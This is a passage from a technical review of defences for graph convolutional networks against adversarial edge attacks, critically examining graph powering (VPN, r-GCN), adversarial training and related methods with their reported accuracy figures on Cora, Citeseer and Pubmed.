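Jin and colleagues describe θ as a learned parameter. On Citeseer, its trained values are 0.00315 at distance 2 and 0.00311 at distance 3, with a p-value below 0.00001. They conclude that the network gives more weight to closer neighbours.

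The low learning rate makes this hard to accept. Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, so one step moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most. Over the preprint's 200 steps, each θₖ could move by only about 0.002. The trained values are about 0.003, so they must have started at about 0.001 or more, and much of their final size comes from the starting value. The preprint does not give that value, and it explains the low learning rate only as a way to stabilise training.

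The two trained values differ by 0.00004, which equals four steps of Adam. The paper also does not say which hypothesis the p-value is for. If the test was whether θ differs from zero, a nonzero starting value would be enough to produce that p-value.

The report omits θ₁, the weight at distance 1, but θ₁ must be much larger than the weights at distances 2 and 3. If it were also about 0.003, each node would receive almost no information beyond its own features, and accuracy on Citeseer would be close to the 46.5% of a network without edges, far below VPN's 71.7%. If θ₁ is near 1, one direct neighbour counts as much as about 320 nodes at distance 2 or 3. After pruning, a typical node has only a few neighbours at any distance, so the distant ones contribute less than 1% as much as the direct ones.

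On Citeseer, then, VPN is probably close to an ordinary GCN on a pruned citation graph, but this may not hold on other graphs. In an illustration on a block-model graph, Jin and colleagues use an operator of order 5 with weight 1 at distance 1 and 0.1 at the other distances, which gives distant nodes meaningful influence. They also call this operator "learned", although the round weights look hand-picked.

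### Pruning is a defence in itself

Step 2 prunes direct edges as well as the new, longer-range pairs. It keeps a real citation only if the two papers' features are close enough for it to be chosen over other candidates within r steps. If the distant candidates then receive a weight of 0.003, choosing one in place of a direct edge in effect deletes that edge.

Like the filter by Wu and colleagues, this rule should remove many false edges with or without powering, but an attacker who knows the rule can look for node pairs that pass it.

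Euclidean distance is also a questionable measure of similarity for lists of words. Suppose that each feature is 1 if a vocabulary word occurs in a paper and 0 otherwise, and that a paper contains 20 of these words. A second paper of 20 words that shares five of them is at a squared distance of 30, while a paper of only five words, none of them shared, is closer, at 25. Dividing each paper's features by their sum, a common preprocessing step, reverses this bias toward short papers, so that a paper of 60 words that shares none ranks ahead of the one that shares five. Jin and colleagues mention cosine and correlation distance as alternatives.

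The VPN paper reports no experiment that separates the effect of pruning from that of powering. It would help to test VPN without pruning, and a plain GCN with the same pruning applied to its direct edges. The PowerLaplacian baseline sounds like VPN without pruning, but it appears to use a power of the matrix, not of the graph.

The paper does say that robustness is not sensitive to s, but comparing its two versions does not show whether this is true. With 10% of Cora's edges changed by DICE, VPN's accuracy was 76.9% in the preprint and 75.0% in the later version, which prunes more strictly. But the accuracy of r-GCN, the paper's other method, rose from 77.0% to 78.6% between versions even though it involves no pruning, so something else must have changed as well.

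### Normalising with the original degrees

An ordinary GCN normalises its matrix by that matrix's own row sums, which keeps every eigenvalue between −1 and 1. VPN normalises its new matrix by the degrees of the original graph. One likely advantage is that these degrees are always positive. The weights θ may be negative, so the new matrix could have zero or negative row sums, and a D^(−1/2) computed from them would not exist.

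Without pruning, the mismatch would be serious. Take a hub with nine neighbours that have no other edges, and set θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = θ₂ = 1. At order 2, all ten nodes are linked to one another, but each outer node still has a degree of 1 for the purpose of normalisation. The leading eigenvalue is then

1/10 + 9 × 1/2 = 4.6

and 98% of the eigenvector's squared length lies on the outer nodes. If every eigenvalue grew by the same factor, the learned weights could compensate. Here a few nodes around one hub gain much more than the rest of the graph, which is the fault that powering was meant to repair.

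Pruning limits this. If each node keeps at most s·d neighbours, θ₀ is 0 and no other weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, then the absolute values of the entries in node i's row of D⁻¹(I + …) add up to at most (1 + s·dᵢ)/(1 + dᵢ), which is never more than s. That matrix has the same eigenvalues as the operator, so they all lie between −s and s. With s slightly above 1, this range is almost the usual one. With the preprint's doubling, it runs from −2 to 2, the same upper limit that led Kipf and Welling to change their normalisation.

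### How far one false edge reaches

Suppose an attacker joins two distant nodes, u and v, each in a region without short cycles where every node has four neighbours. Both u and v have four nodes one step away and 12 nodes two steps away.

The false edge adds one new pair to a GCN layer. At order 2, it adds nine: u with v, u with v's four neighbours, and v with u's four neighbours. At order 3, it adds a further 12 + 12 + 4 × 4 = 40, for a total of 49.

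That comparison is biased against powering, because a second GCN layer also spreads the edit. The table shows the number of new node pairs between which information can flow.

| Operator | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 1 | 9 |
| Powered, order 2 | 9 | 217 |
| Powered, order 3 | 49 | 3,241 |

A six-layer GCN would also have 3,241 new pairs, so the wider reach is the price of looking six steps out, however a network does it. (In Cora, with only 2,708 nodes, regions this large would overlap, and the last figure is only a rough guide.)

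Reach also differs from influence, because a powered operator spreads its weight over many more nodes. To compare the two, the next table uses a simplified model with plain averages instead of normalised sums, equal weight for every distance and no pruning. It shows how much of node u's average, after two layers, comes from v's side of the false edge. The number of neighbours given for v is the number before the attack.

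| False neighbour v | Ordinary GCN | Powered, order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 11% | 0.7% |
| 4 neighbours | 17% | 24% |
| 100 neighbours | 19% | 88% |

Powering almost cancels the effect of a false edge to an isolated node, the kind of edge that did the most damage in the one-layer GCN example. But a false edge to a hub brings in the hub's whole neighbourhood. In an ordinary GCN, normalisation gives a well-connected false neighbour less weight than these plain averages suggest, so powering changes the attacker's best target from an isolated node to a hub.

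Nodes with few edges are still the easiest targets. If u has only one real neighbour and v has four, then v and those four neighbours supply 39% of u's average in the GCN and 56% in the powered network.

Jin and colleagues point to the same weakness when they discuss Pubmed, where their methods help less. They conjecture that graphs with many high-degree nodes are harder to defend, because one link to such a node brings in many irrelevant nodes.

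Pruning changes these shares considerably. When v has four neighbours, u has 69 candidates within three steps, 17 of them on the false side, and keeps only five or six of the 69. If the false candidates have different features, few of them survive. If v is a hub with 100 neighbours, 401 of the 453 candidates are false, and it is much more likely that some of them resemble u. On Citeseer, the tiny weights at distances 2 and 3 would make most of this irrelevant, but they would also remove the dilution that protects u from an isolated false neighbour.

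Powering is more useful against deletions. If papers u, w and x all cite one another and the attacker deletes the edge between u and w, those two are still two steps apart through x. An ordinary GCN layer no longer connects them, but a powered operator still does, with weight θ₂. How much this helps again depends on the size of θ₂.

### What Propositions 4 and 5 establish

The output of an L-layer VPN at any node depends only on nodes within L × r steps (Proposition 4). Each multiplication by the operator extends this range by at most r steps, and the ReLU doesn't extend it because it acts on each node separately. Two layers of order 3 therefore reach six steps, compared with two for the usual two-layer GCN.

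The proposition treats the operator as fixed, but the second round of pruning makes it depend on hidden features. If the defender recomputes those features on an attacked graph, an edit can change which neighbours a node keeps, and its effects can travel up to nine steps.

Proposition 5 concerns a graph with two communities, where ν is the vector of community labels, each 1 or −1. It assumes that the operator has a spectral gap, that its two leading eigenvectors are close to multiples of the all-ones vector 1 and ν, and that both are linear combinations of the columns of the feature matrix X. Under these assumptions, there are weights with which a two-layer GCN recovers the communities with high probability.

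The proof constructs the weights. Leaving out the small errors:

1. Choose W₁ so that XW₁ has the two columns 1 and ν. Multiplying by the operator gives λ₁1 and λ₂ν, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the leading eigenvalues.
2. The ReLU leaves the first column alone. In the second, it replaces −λ₂ with 0, which gives λ₂(ν + 1)/2.
3. Multiplying by the operator again gives λ₁²1 and (λ₂²ν + λ₁λ₂1)/2.
4. Multiply the second column by 2/λ₂² and subtract the first divided by λ₁λ₂. The constant parts cancel and leave ν. The opposite signs give −ν, so the two outputs always favour the right community.

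Jin and colleagues add that these weights contain the eigenvalues in their denominators, so larger eigenvalues should make learning more stable.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them from a few labels. Step 1 requires weights that already pick out the communities. In the block-model experiment, each node's only feature is its identity, so the first layer has 64,000 weights for 4,000 nodes, while a label rate of 0.5% provides 20 labels.

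The assumptions also make the operator unnecessary. If ν is a combination of the columns of X, a linear classifier can recover the communities from the features alone, so the identity matrix would work just as well as the operator. The proposition therefore gives no reason to prefer an operator with a spectral gap.

Proposition 5 also does not connect well with Theorem 3. It requires the second eigenvector to match the communities almost perfectly, which is impossible in the sparse graphs the theorem covers, where the theorem yields eigenvectors good enough only for weak recovery. A gap could still help training, since the operator amplifies the community signal relative to everything else before any training. This makes better results with few labels plausible, but neither proposition proves them.

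### Other networks that look several steps out

Several earlier designs widen a GCN's view with powers of Â:

- SGC, the network proposed in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, removes the ReLU between layers. It computes softmax(Â^K XW), with a single weight matrix.
- N-GCN, which Abu-El-Haija and colleagues proposed in 2018, runs separate GCNs on different powers of Â and learns how to combine their outputs.
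- MixHop, which Abu-El-Haija and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines the powers within each layer. It computes ÂʲHWⱼ for several values of j, each with its own weight matrix, and places the results side by side.

All three use matrices with the same eigenvectors as Â. Jin and colleagues object that they therefore share its weak spectral separation and may be even more sensitive to edits. VPN avoids this by ignoring how many paths connect two nodes, but that discards useful information. Two papers with ten common neighbours get the same entry as two papers with only one, although the first pair is more likely to share a subject.

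Their other objection is that separate weight matrices for each distance make overfitting more likely. On Cora, VPN's first layer has 1,433 × 16 = 22,928 weights, plus four distance weights. A MixHop layer with three powers, each of the same width, has 68,784 weights to learn from 140 labels. Yet in their own results on clean data, MixHop beats VPN by a point on Pubmed, which has only 60 labels.

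The extra matrices let MixHop weight individual features differently at each distance. It can, for example, detect words that are common among a paper's direct neighbours but rare further out. VPN can only scale all the features at a given distance up or down together.

Khan and colleagues later proposed a defence that also uses higher-order neighbours and that they say remains computationally efficient. It filters the graph's frequencies, so it reweights the existing eigenvectors, whereas VPN replaces them.

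### Memory and running time on large graphs

Designs based on powers of Â don't need to store those powers. For example, a program can compute Â³H by multiplying H by Â three times. VPN can't use this shortcut because A^[3] is not a product of simpler matrices, so the program must first find the pairs of nodes at each distance.

Jin and colleagues say that pruning keeps the computation their methods need similar to that of an ordinary GCN. This is reasonable for training, since each node ends up with about as many neighbours as before. But the comparison leaves out the search for candidates before pruning, which has to examine every pair of nodes within r steps of each other.

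The search is manageable on the citation graphs. A full table of all pairs in Pubmed, the largest of them, has 389 million entries and takes about 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. Denser graphs can require far more comparisons. If each node has 50 neighbours and there are few short cycles, about 120,000 nodes lie within three steps of each node, so a graph of 2.5 million nodes has roughly 150 billion pairs to compare.

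A program can avoid storing all the pairs by handling one node at a time, ranking its candidates and keeping only the closest s·d. This keeps memory use modest, but the running time still grows with the number of pairs, and the second round of pruning repeats the ranking. Hubs add many pairs even at order 2, since a node with 10,000 neighbours puts about 50 million pairs within two steps of each other.

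## Training on several graphs: powered graphs and attacked graphs

The other defence that Jin and colleagues propose, r-GCN, keeps the ordinary GCN operator and changes only the training. (It is unrelated to RGCN, a 2019 defence that represents nodes as Gaussian distributions.) The network has one set of weights W, which must work both on the original graph G and on powered graphs made from it:

minimise ℓ(W; G) + α₂ℓ(W; G⁽²⁾) + … + αᵣℓ(W; G⁽ʳ⁾)

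Here G⁽ᵏ⁾ is the powered graph of order k, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss on the labelled nodes, and αₖ is the weight given to each powered graph. Only the edges differ between terms, since all of them use the same features and labels.

Jin and colleagues describe this as training on a sequence of graphs. In their experiments, however, α is 0.5 for one order (4 for Cora and Citeseer, 3 for Pubmed) and 0 for all others, so the network trains on two graphs, with the original counting twice as much as the powered one. They present the extra term as a regulariser in their preprint, so the trained network presumably makes its predictions from the original graph alone, like any other GCN.

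### Why a second graph might help

One of their reasons for fitting two graphs at once is that it should reduce variance when labels are scarce. The learned weights should then depend less on which papers happen to have labels. This is plausible because, in a two-layer GCN, the loss on a labelled paper depends only on the words in papers up to two steps away. If every Citeseer paper had the average number of neighbours, the 120 labelled papers and everything within two steps of them would total about 1,100 papers, a third of the graph. A word that occurs only in the other two thirds has no effect on the loss, so the network learns nothing about it. On a powered graph of order 4, two layers reach eight steps, so many more words affect the loss.

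The drawback is that distant papers are weaker evidence. In the block-model graph of 4,000 nodes, 95% of a node's neighbours belong to its own community, compared with about 86% in the powered graph of order 4.

Their other reason is robustness, since a network trained on a wider range of graphs is more likely to have seen something like the attacked graph. This is wrong if similarity means having the same edges. A powered graph keeps every original edge and adds edges only between nodes that a short path already connects. Attackers delete edges or join unrelated regions, and powering does neither.

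Powering also changes a graph far more than an attack does. An attacker with a 5% budget makes 271 edits to Cora, which leaves the graph nearly identical to the original. Powering Cora to order 4 would add about 210,000 edges if every paper had four neighbours and there were no short cycles.

A weaker version of the argument holds. A GCN mostly uses averages over neighbours, so the mix of communities among those neighbours matters most. If DICE changes 10% of the edges in the block-model graph, the share of neighbours from a node's own community falls from 95% to 90%. The 90% share lies between the shares in the two training graphs, so weights that suit both graphs may also work under this attack.

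This training does not include neighbourhoods like those in an attack on a single node, where most of the neighbours may be false. Adding random edges during training would also produce more mixed neighbourhoods, so it would be a good control for the effect of powering. The benefit is also not reliable. When A_abr added 10% more edges to Cora, r-GCN reached 79.6% accuracy, slightly below the plain GCN's 80.3%.

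### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training takes a more direct route and trains the network on graphs that an attack has altered. Xu and colleagues built a version around their projected gradient attack, with the objective

minimise over W the maximum over s of ℓ(W; s), subject to Σs ≤ Δ and 0 ≤ s ≤ 1

where s holds the fractional edge changes. Training alternates between two steps for 1,000 rounds:

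1. Keep the weights fixed and run 20 steps of the attack, which push the edge changes towards a higher loss.
2. Keep the edges fixed and take one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the attacked graph.

The attack therefore keeps adapting to the network as it learns. The edges stay fractional throughout because the loop omits the final step of sampling whole edges. Xu and colleagues also increased the number of hidden features from 16 to 32 because the network has a harder task to learn.

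With a 5% budget in both training and testing, the error rate under attack fell from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora and from 36.0% to 32.2% on Citeseer. On the clean graphs, it stayed within 0.2 points of an ordinary GCN's. Jin and colleagues suspected that adversarial training would reduce clean accuracy, but at this budget it did not. Larger training budgets did have a cost, as these error rates on Cora show:

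| Training | No attack | Attack at 5% | Attack at 10% | Attack at 15% | Attack at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.1% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| Adversarial, 5% budget | 18.2% | 22.0% | 32.1% | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| Adversarial, 10% budget | 19.0% | 23.9% | 26.4% | 33.4% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial, 15% budget | 20.2% | 24.8% | 27.7% | 29.7% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial, 20% budget | 21.3% | 26.5% | 31.0% | 32.9% | 33.5% |

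For each attack budget, the best network is the one trained at that budget. A network trained at a 5% budget has almost no advantage over an ordinary GCN once the attacker can change 10% of the edges. The defender therefore has to guess the attacker's budget fairly well. Xu and colleagues recommend training at 10%.

In *GraphDefense*, Wang, Liu and Hsieh (2019) train a GCN on attacked graphs when few nodes are labelled. The loss on the labelled nodes depends only on their surroundings, so an attack that raises this loss hardly changes the rest of the graph, and training on the attacked graph does little for most test nodes. They therefore train an ordinary GCN first and use its predictions as labels for the unlabelled nodes. In each round, they then attack one random group of nodes, leave another group clean, and retrain the network on both. The attack can give edges any weight, even a negative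 one, because the training graphs need not be ones that a real attacker could produce.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 15% of the nodes labelled. When an attacker changed 100 edges to mislead a group of 100 Cora nodes, a plain GCN's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 40.8%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 69.2% with GraphDefense, 49.2% with adversarial training on whole edges, and 47.4% with random edge dropping during training. GraphDefense did not reduce accuracy on the clean Cora graph. Fractional edges had no advantage when the attacker changed one edge to mislead a single Cora node. Accuracy was then 54.0% with GraphDefense and 55.4% with adversarial training on whole edges.

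### When memorising the graph looks like robustness

In these tests, the network trains on the clean graph with the test nodes already in place, and the attacker's edits are the only later change. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that this setup allows a trivial defence. The defender stores the clean graph during training and makes every prediction from that copy, ignoring any later graph. Clean accuracy stays the same, and edge attacks have no effect. Gosch and colleagues prove that this defence gives an optimal solution to the min–max problem, but it is useless in practice because the network would also ignore every genuine new citation.

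Training on predicted labels, known as self-training, allows a subtler form of memorising. The predicted labels carry information from the clean graph. If the network learns to link each paper's words directly to its predicted label, it no longer needs the edges, so attacking them cannot reduce its accuracy.

Xu and colleagues combined adversarial training with training on predicted labels (self-training), so Gosch and colleagues tested the effect of each. They trained a GCN on Cora with self-training, adversarial training, both or neither, and then let an attacker change 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the network less robust. They found the same with other networks, datasets and attack strengths.

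Much of the improvement Xu and colleagues reported therefore probably came from the predicted labels. GraphDefense also uses predicted labels. It did much better than training with whole edges, but this does not rule out memorising, because a stronger attack during training also pushes the network harder to stop using the edges.

Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, a more flexible network, using predicted labels and a training attack with a budget equal to 100% of the edges. Its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant even under severe attacks because it had learned to ignore the graph.

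The tests of r-GCN also keep the test nodes in the graph during training. Since r-GCN learns only from true labels, it has no predicted labels to memorise. But these tests don't measure how robust it would be on papers that join the graph later.

### Filters that adapt to attacked graphs

Gosch and colleagues avoid the problem by testing inductively. They leave the validation and test nodes out of the graph during training and add them afterwards, before the attack. Because the network has never seen these nodes, memorised labels don't help it classify them.

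GPRGNN first computes class scores H from each node's own features, without using the edges. It then mixes the scores:

Z = softmax((γ₀I + γ₁Â + … + γ_KÂᴷ)H)

GPRGNN learns the coefficients γ along with its other weights. A GCN's filter is fixed, so adversarial training can change only how the network uses the features. In GPRGNN, adversarial training can also change how much each frequency counts, or how much a node relies on its own features.

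The table shows accuracy under PR-BCD, the block-wise attack by Geisler and colleagues, run directly against the network being tested. Adversarial training used the same attack with a budget of 20%.

| Graph | Network | Clean | 10% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 79.9% | 59.1% | 44.1% |
| Cora | GPRGNN | 81.8% | 64.3% | 52.0% |
| Cora | GPRGNN, adversarial training | 79.9% | 71.9% | 66.3% |
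| Citeseer | GCN | 72.0% | 51.7% | 38.0% |
| Citeseer | GPRGNN | 74.2% | 55.3% | 45.9% |
| Citeseer | GPRGNN, adversarial training | 72.6% | 67.6% | 64.3% |
| Pubmed | GCN | 77.4% | 54.0% | 39.3% |
| Pubmed | GPRGNN | 78.8% | 57.0% | 42.7% |
| Pubmed | GPRGNN, adversarial training | 80.4% | 73.0% | 68.8% |

These budgets are percentages of the edges at the test nodes, which make up a tenth of the graph, so the attacker changes far fewer edges than if the budgets were percentages of all edges. The results are averages over only three random splits, but the gains are large compared with the reported errors. The same training helps a GCN much less. On Citeseer, with a 25% budget, it raised the GCN's accuracy by about 6 points and GPRGNN's by about 18.

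This result weakens the case for replacing the Laplacian. GPRGNN mixes with a polynomial in Â, which has the same eigenvectors as Â, and Jin and colleagues regard these eigenvectors as too easily disturbed. Yet GPRGNN became much more robust without changing them, though better eigenvectors might still help.

The choice of training attack also affects the filter the model learns. An attacker limited only by a total budget of edge changes can surround one node with false neighbours. When GPRGNN was trained against such an attacker on a small social network, it learned to ignore the edges almost completely. Gosch and colleagues therefore designed LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD that also limits the changes at each node, usually to half its number of edges. LR-BCD goes through candidate edits from highest value to lowest and accepts one only if both nodes and the whole graph have budget left.

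On Citeseer, training with LR-BCD kept the filter broadly low-pass, while training with PR-BCD turned it into a high-pass filter. Each network was somewhat more accurate than the other against the attack it had trained on, but the difference was modest. Under PR-BCD with a 25% budget, accuracy was 60.9% after training with LR-BCD and 64.3% after training with PR-BCD.

The limit per node rounds down, so the attacker cannot change any edges at a node with only one edge. Both training and testing with LR-BCD therefore skip the nodes that a single false edge can harm most.

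### Cheaper substitutes for attacked graphs

Searching for damaging edges at every training step is slow. The spectral adversarial training of Li and colleagues avoids the search by perturbing eigenvalues and eigenvectors instead of edges:

1. Keep only the leading components of Â, 30 for the smaller citation graphs and 150 for Pubmed.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the eigenvectors, and move them a distance of 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss. Do the same separately for the eigenvalues.
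3. Add half of each of the two resulting losses to the ordinary loss, and update the weights.

After such a move, the matrix generally no longer corresponds to any graph, so training covers changes that no attacker could make. It also misses some real attacks, such as edge edits that bring in components from outside the leading 30. The moves are also small, since a distance of 0.1 is about 2% of the combined length of 30 eigenvectors. A single edited edge can rotate an eigenvector much further if its eigenvalue is close to another.

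Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 test nodes, allowing as many changes to each as it had edges. They also tested a version that keeps only the leading components, without any adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on the whole test set for clean graphs and on the targets for attacked ones:

| Graph and attack | Plain GCN | Leading components only | With spectral adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
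| Cora, clean | 86.6% | 78.3% | 84.7% |
| Cora, Nettack | 5.3% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| Cora, projected gradient | 7.0% | 56.1% | 69.6% |
| Pubmed, clean | 85.6% | 79.8% | 85.5% |
| Pubmed, Nettack | 3.4% | 77.0% | 82.0% |
| Pubmed, projected gradient | 4.6% | 69.6% | 75.8% |

Most of the robustness comes from discarding the other components. Adversarial training mainly recovers the clean accuracy that this loses, and it adds useful robustness against the projected gradient attack. However, Li and colleagues designed both attacks against a plain GCN and transferred them to the defended network. The results are therefore little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who deliberately disturbs the components it keeps.

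*AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient search with a second neural network, a generator, which takes the features of two nodes and outputs a probability of flipping the edge between them. This probability serves as a fractional edge change, as in the projected gradient attack. A third network, the discriminator, penalises unrealistic graphs, and the classifier is trained on the altered graph. This limits training to plausible changes, but an attacker may be able to do a lot of damage within the budget using a few edits that look odd. AdvSynGNN also adds a new attention mechanism, a step that corrects predictions, and an ensemble, so its overall accuracy does not isolate the generator's contribution.

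### Cost, assumptions and clean accuracy

An ordinary GCN needs about 200 training steps. The method of Xu and colleagues takes 1,000, each with 20 attack steps and one weight update. That makes 21,000 gradient computations, about 100 times as many as for an ordinary GCN, and on Cora most of them cover all 3.7 million pairs of nodes. PR-BCD saves memory but still repeats the attack throughout training.

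Spectral adversarial training is much faster. After the initial decomposition, it adds two forward passes and one backward pass to each training step. If the graph changes, the defender has to recompute the leading components.

r-GCN has no search at all. Each training step needs one extra pass, though on a much denser graph: by the rough estimate for Cora, it has about 40 times as many edges as the original. Unlike VPN, r-GCN does not prune these edges. Once trained, it costs no more to use than an ordinary GCN.

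r-GCN also does not require the defender to choose an attack or a budget. Adversarial training does, and a wrong choice can remove most of the benefit. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a GCN trained on projected gradient attacks classified 45.2% of Cora targets correctly under that attack, but only 10.1% under Nettack. The corresponding figures for a plain GCN were 7.0% and 5.3%. On the other hand, nothing in r-GCN's training pushes the network to withstand the most damaging edits, whatever the budget.

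Clean accuracy gives little reason to prefer either approach. r-GCN roughly matches a plain GCN on Cora. Adversarial training lowered GPRGNN's accuracy by about two points on Cora but raised it by a similar amount on Pubmed. Robustness is harder to compare, because Gosch and colleagues attacked each network using its own weights, while Jin and colleagues used no attacks designed against r-GCN.

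## Reading the reported gains of graph powering

All the published accuracy figures for VPN and r-GCN appear to come from Jin and colleagues' 2021 paper and the appendix to its preprint. They compare the two methods with a plain GCN and several other networks, first on clean citation graphs and then under five attacks. They also test VPN on stochastic block models with unedited edges.

### Small gains on clean graphs

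| Network | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.3% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| SGC | 71.9% | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| RGCN | 71.2% | 82.8% | 79.1% |
| MixHop | 71.4% | 81.9% | 80.8% |
| r-GCN | 71.3% | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| VPN | 71.7% | 82.3% | 79.8% |

VPN comes second on every graph, behind SGC on Citeseer, RGCN on Cora and MixHop on Pubmed. It beats the plain GCN on all three, but the test set has only 1,000 papers, so its 0.8-point lead on Cora amounts to eight papers.

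The comparison also slightly favours the new methods. Jin and colleagues trained each new method from 100 random starting points and reported the average test accuracy of the 50 runs with the best validation accuracy. The GCN figures are the ones Kipf and Welling published. The RGCN figures, including the reported spread, match the ten-run averages that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues published when they introduced that network in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. Jin and colleagues therefore probably copied both sets of figures rather than rerunning the two networks and averaging the better half of the runs.

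This selection can explain at most part of VPN's lead. If the runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, keeping the better half raises the average by at most 0.4 points, which is up to half of VPN's lead on Cora. The increase is smaller if validation accuracy predicts test accuracy imperfectly. On Citeseer, the choice of baseline matters more. When Zhu and colleagues ran a GCN themselves, it reached 70.9%, which would cut VPN's lead from 1.4 points to 0.8.

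They also tested GAT, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It reached 72.5% on Citeseer and 83.0% on Cora, better than any network in the table, but its accuracy fell quickly once they added random edges. Jin and colleagues left GAT out of the table. They concede that simpler tricks can achieve higher clean accuracy, and say their main contribution is robustness without a loss of clean accuracy.

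### Accuracy with a tenth of the edges changed

For the attack tests, Jin and colleagues trained each network on the clean graph and measured its accuracy on an altered one. They altered the graph with DICE, the two spectral attacks A_DW3 (which deletes edges) and A_abr (which adds them), and the two versions of Metattack, at six budgets from 5% to 30% of the edges. Each reported accuracy is an average over 20 random starting points on a single attacked graph. Both versions of Metattack ran out of memory on Pubmed.

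The table shows accuracy at a budget of 10%. It leaves out Meta-Train, whose results resemble those of Meta-Self.

| Attack | Graph | GCN | RGCN | r-GCN | VPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Citeseer | 66.3% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| DICE | Cora | 76.7% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 75.0% |
| DICE | Pubmed | 73.0% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 74.4% |
| A_DW3 | Citeseer | 68.4% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| A_DW3 | Cora | 79.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
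| A_DW3 | Pubmed | 77.8% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 78.6% |
| A_abr | Citeseer | 67.8% | 70.2% | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| A_abr | Cora | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 81.1% |
| A_abr | Pubmed | 74.3% | 77.0% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Meta-Self | Citeseer | 64.7% | 67.3% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Meta-Self | Cora | 76.8% | 78.4% | 77.8% | 78.0% |

One of the two powering methods has the highest accuracy in ten of the eleven rows. VPN is also ahead of a plain GCN in 71 of 78 comparisons across all attacks, graphs and budgets.

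VPN and r-GCN beat RGCN by much less than they beat a plain GCN. VPN's largest gain over the plain GCN in the table is 3.5 points, under Meta-Self on Citeseer, but RGCN gains 2.6 points there. VPN beats RGCN in 62 of the 78 comparisons, usually by less than a point. Averaged over the eleven rows, RGCN beats the plain GCN by 1.3 points, VPN by 1.5 and r-GCN by 1.7.

r-GCN's result is awkward for the argument against the Laplacian. It still uses the ordinary operator Â, yet it does as well as the network with the new one. RGCN also keeps the normalised adjacency matrix. So does MixHop, which Jin and colleagues expected to be vulnerable because of its extra weights. In their own results at 10%, MixHop matches or beats the plain GCN in all eleven settings, by about one point on average.

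Part of VPN's lead over the GCN under attack comes from its higher accuracy on clean graphs. On Cora, it leads by 0.8 points on the clean graph and under both A_DW3 and A_abr. Its lead on Pubmed is also unchanged under A_DW3, so VPN loses exactly as much accuracy as the GCN in all three settings. Averaged over the mix of graphs in the table, the clean lead is 1.0 points for VPN and 0.5 for r-GCN. Subtracting these from their leads under attack leaves about 0.5 points of extra robustness for VPN and 1.2 for r-GCN. These numbers are rough because the clean figures come from a different set of runs, but they suggest that r-GCN improves robustness more than VPN does.

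VPN's clearest failure is under DICE on Cora:

| Budget | GCN | r-GCN | VPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.2% | 80.6% | 78.4% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 78.6% | 75.0% |
| 15% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 72.6% |
| 20% | 72.5% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| 25% | 70.2% | 72.7% | 69.4% |
| 30% | 69.9% | 72.9% | 69.7% |

On Cora, VPN is less accurate than the plain GCN at every DICE attack budget, even though its clean accuracy is higher. Graph powering should in theory tolerate random edits like these, and on Citeseer VPN beats the GCN under DICE. Jin and colleagues do not discuss the Cora result.

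The results for matrix powers may be weaker evidence than they appear for powering the graph instead. With 10% of edges added by A_abr, a GCN that uses the third power of the adjacency matrix drops to 59.0% on Citeseer, compared with 70.8% for VPN. But VPN's trained weights on Citeseer are very small beyond direct neighbours, so it may have escaped the damage simply because it hardly used distant papers.

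### Weak attacks and noisy figures

The first version of the paper, from 2019, had "against Evasion Attacks" in its title. Jin and colleagues later dropped the phrase, but they still test only evasion attacks and never train either network on a poisoned graph. The attacks are also not adapted to VPN's pruning or its wider reach, so the results show how well the defences withstand edits that were not designed to defeat them.

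Some of these attacks barely reduce the accuracy of an undefended network. Under A_DW3, the plain GCN's accuracy on Citeseer stays between 68.4% and 68.9% at all six budgets. Ten of the eleven networks have the same average accuracy at a 25% budget as at 30%. The attack may have run out of edges to delete, since it leaves one edge per node and Citeseer has few more edges than nodes. Yet Jin and colleagues feature A_DW3 in the main text, including the figure that introduces their results, and report the other attacks only in the appendix.

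Jin and colleagues describe all five attacks as strong, but DICE, the random baseline, often does the most damage. On Cora, it lowers the plain GCN's accuracy to 69.9% at a 30% budget, while the other four leave it between 75.6% and 77.8%. Metattack's weakness is unsurprising because it is a poisoning attack.

The VPN tests could have used a stronger evasion attack. With a budget of 5% of Cora's edges, the projected gradient attack of Xu and colleagues lowered a GCN's accuracy by about 10 points, to 72.0%. Meta-Self, the most damaging attack in the VPN tests at that budget, lowered it by 2.8 points. DICE needed about 20% of the edges to do as much harm as the projected gradient attack did with 5%. When an attack lowers the undefended network's accuracy by only two or three points, no defence can show a large gain against it, and we can infer little from a small gain about how the defence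 would perform under a stronger attack.

The reported error margins reflect only the random starting points and leave out the noise from using one attacked graph per setting. On Cora, the plain GCN scores 76.0% when Meta-Train changes 20% of the edges and 79.1% when it changes 25%. All eleven networks score higher at 25%, so that graph must have been less damaging. This matters less for comparing networks, since they are all tested on the same graph, but another attacked graph could still change a ranking that depends on half a point.

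At least two entries look like errors:

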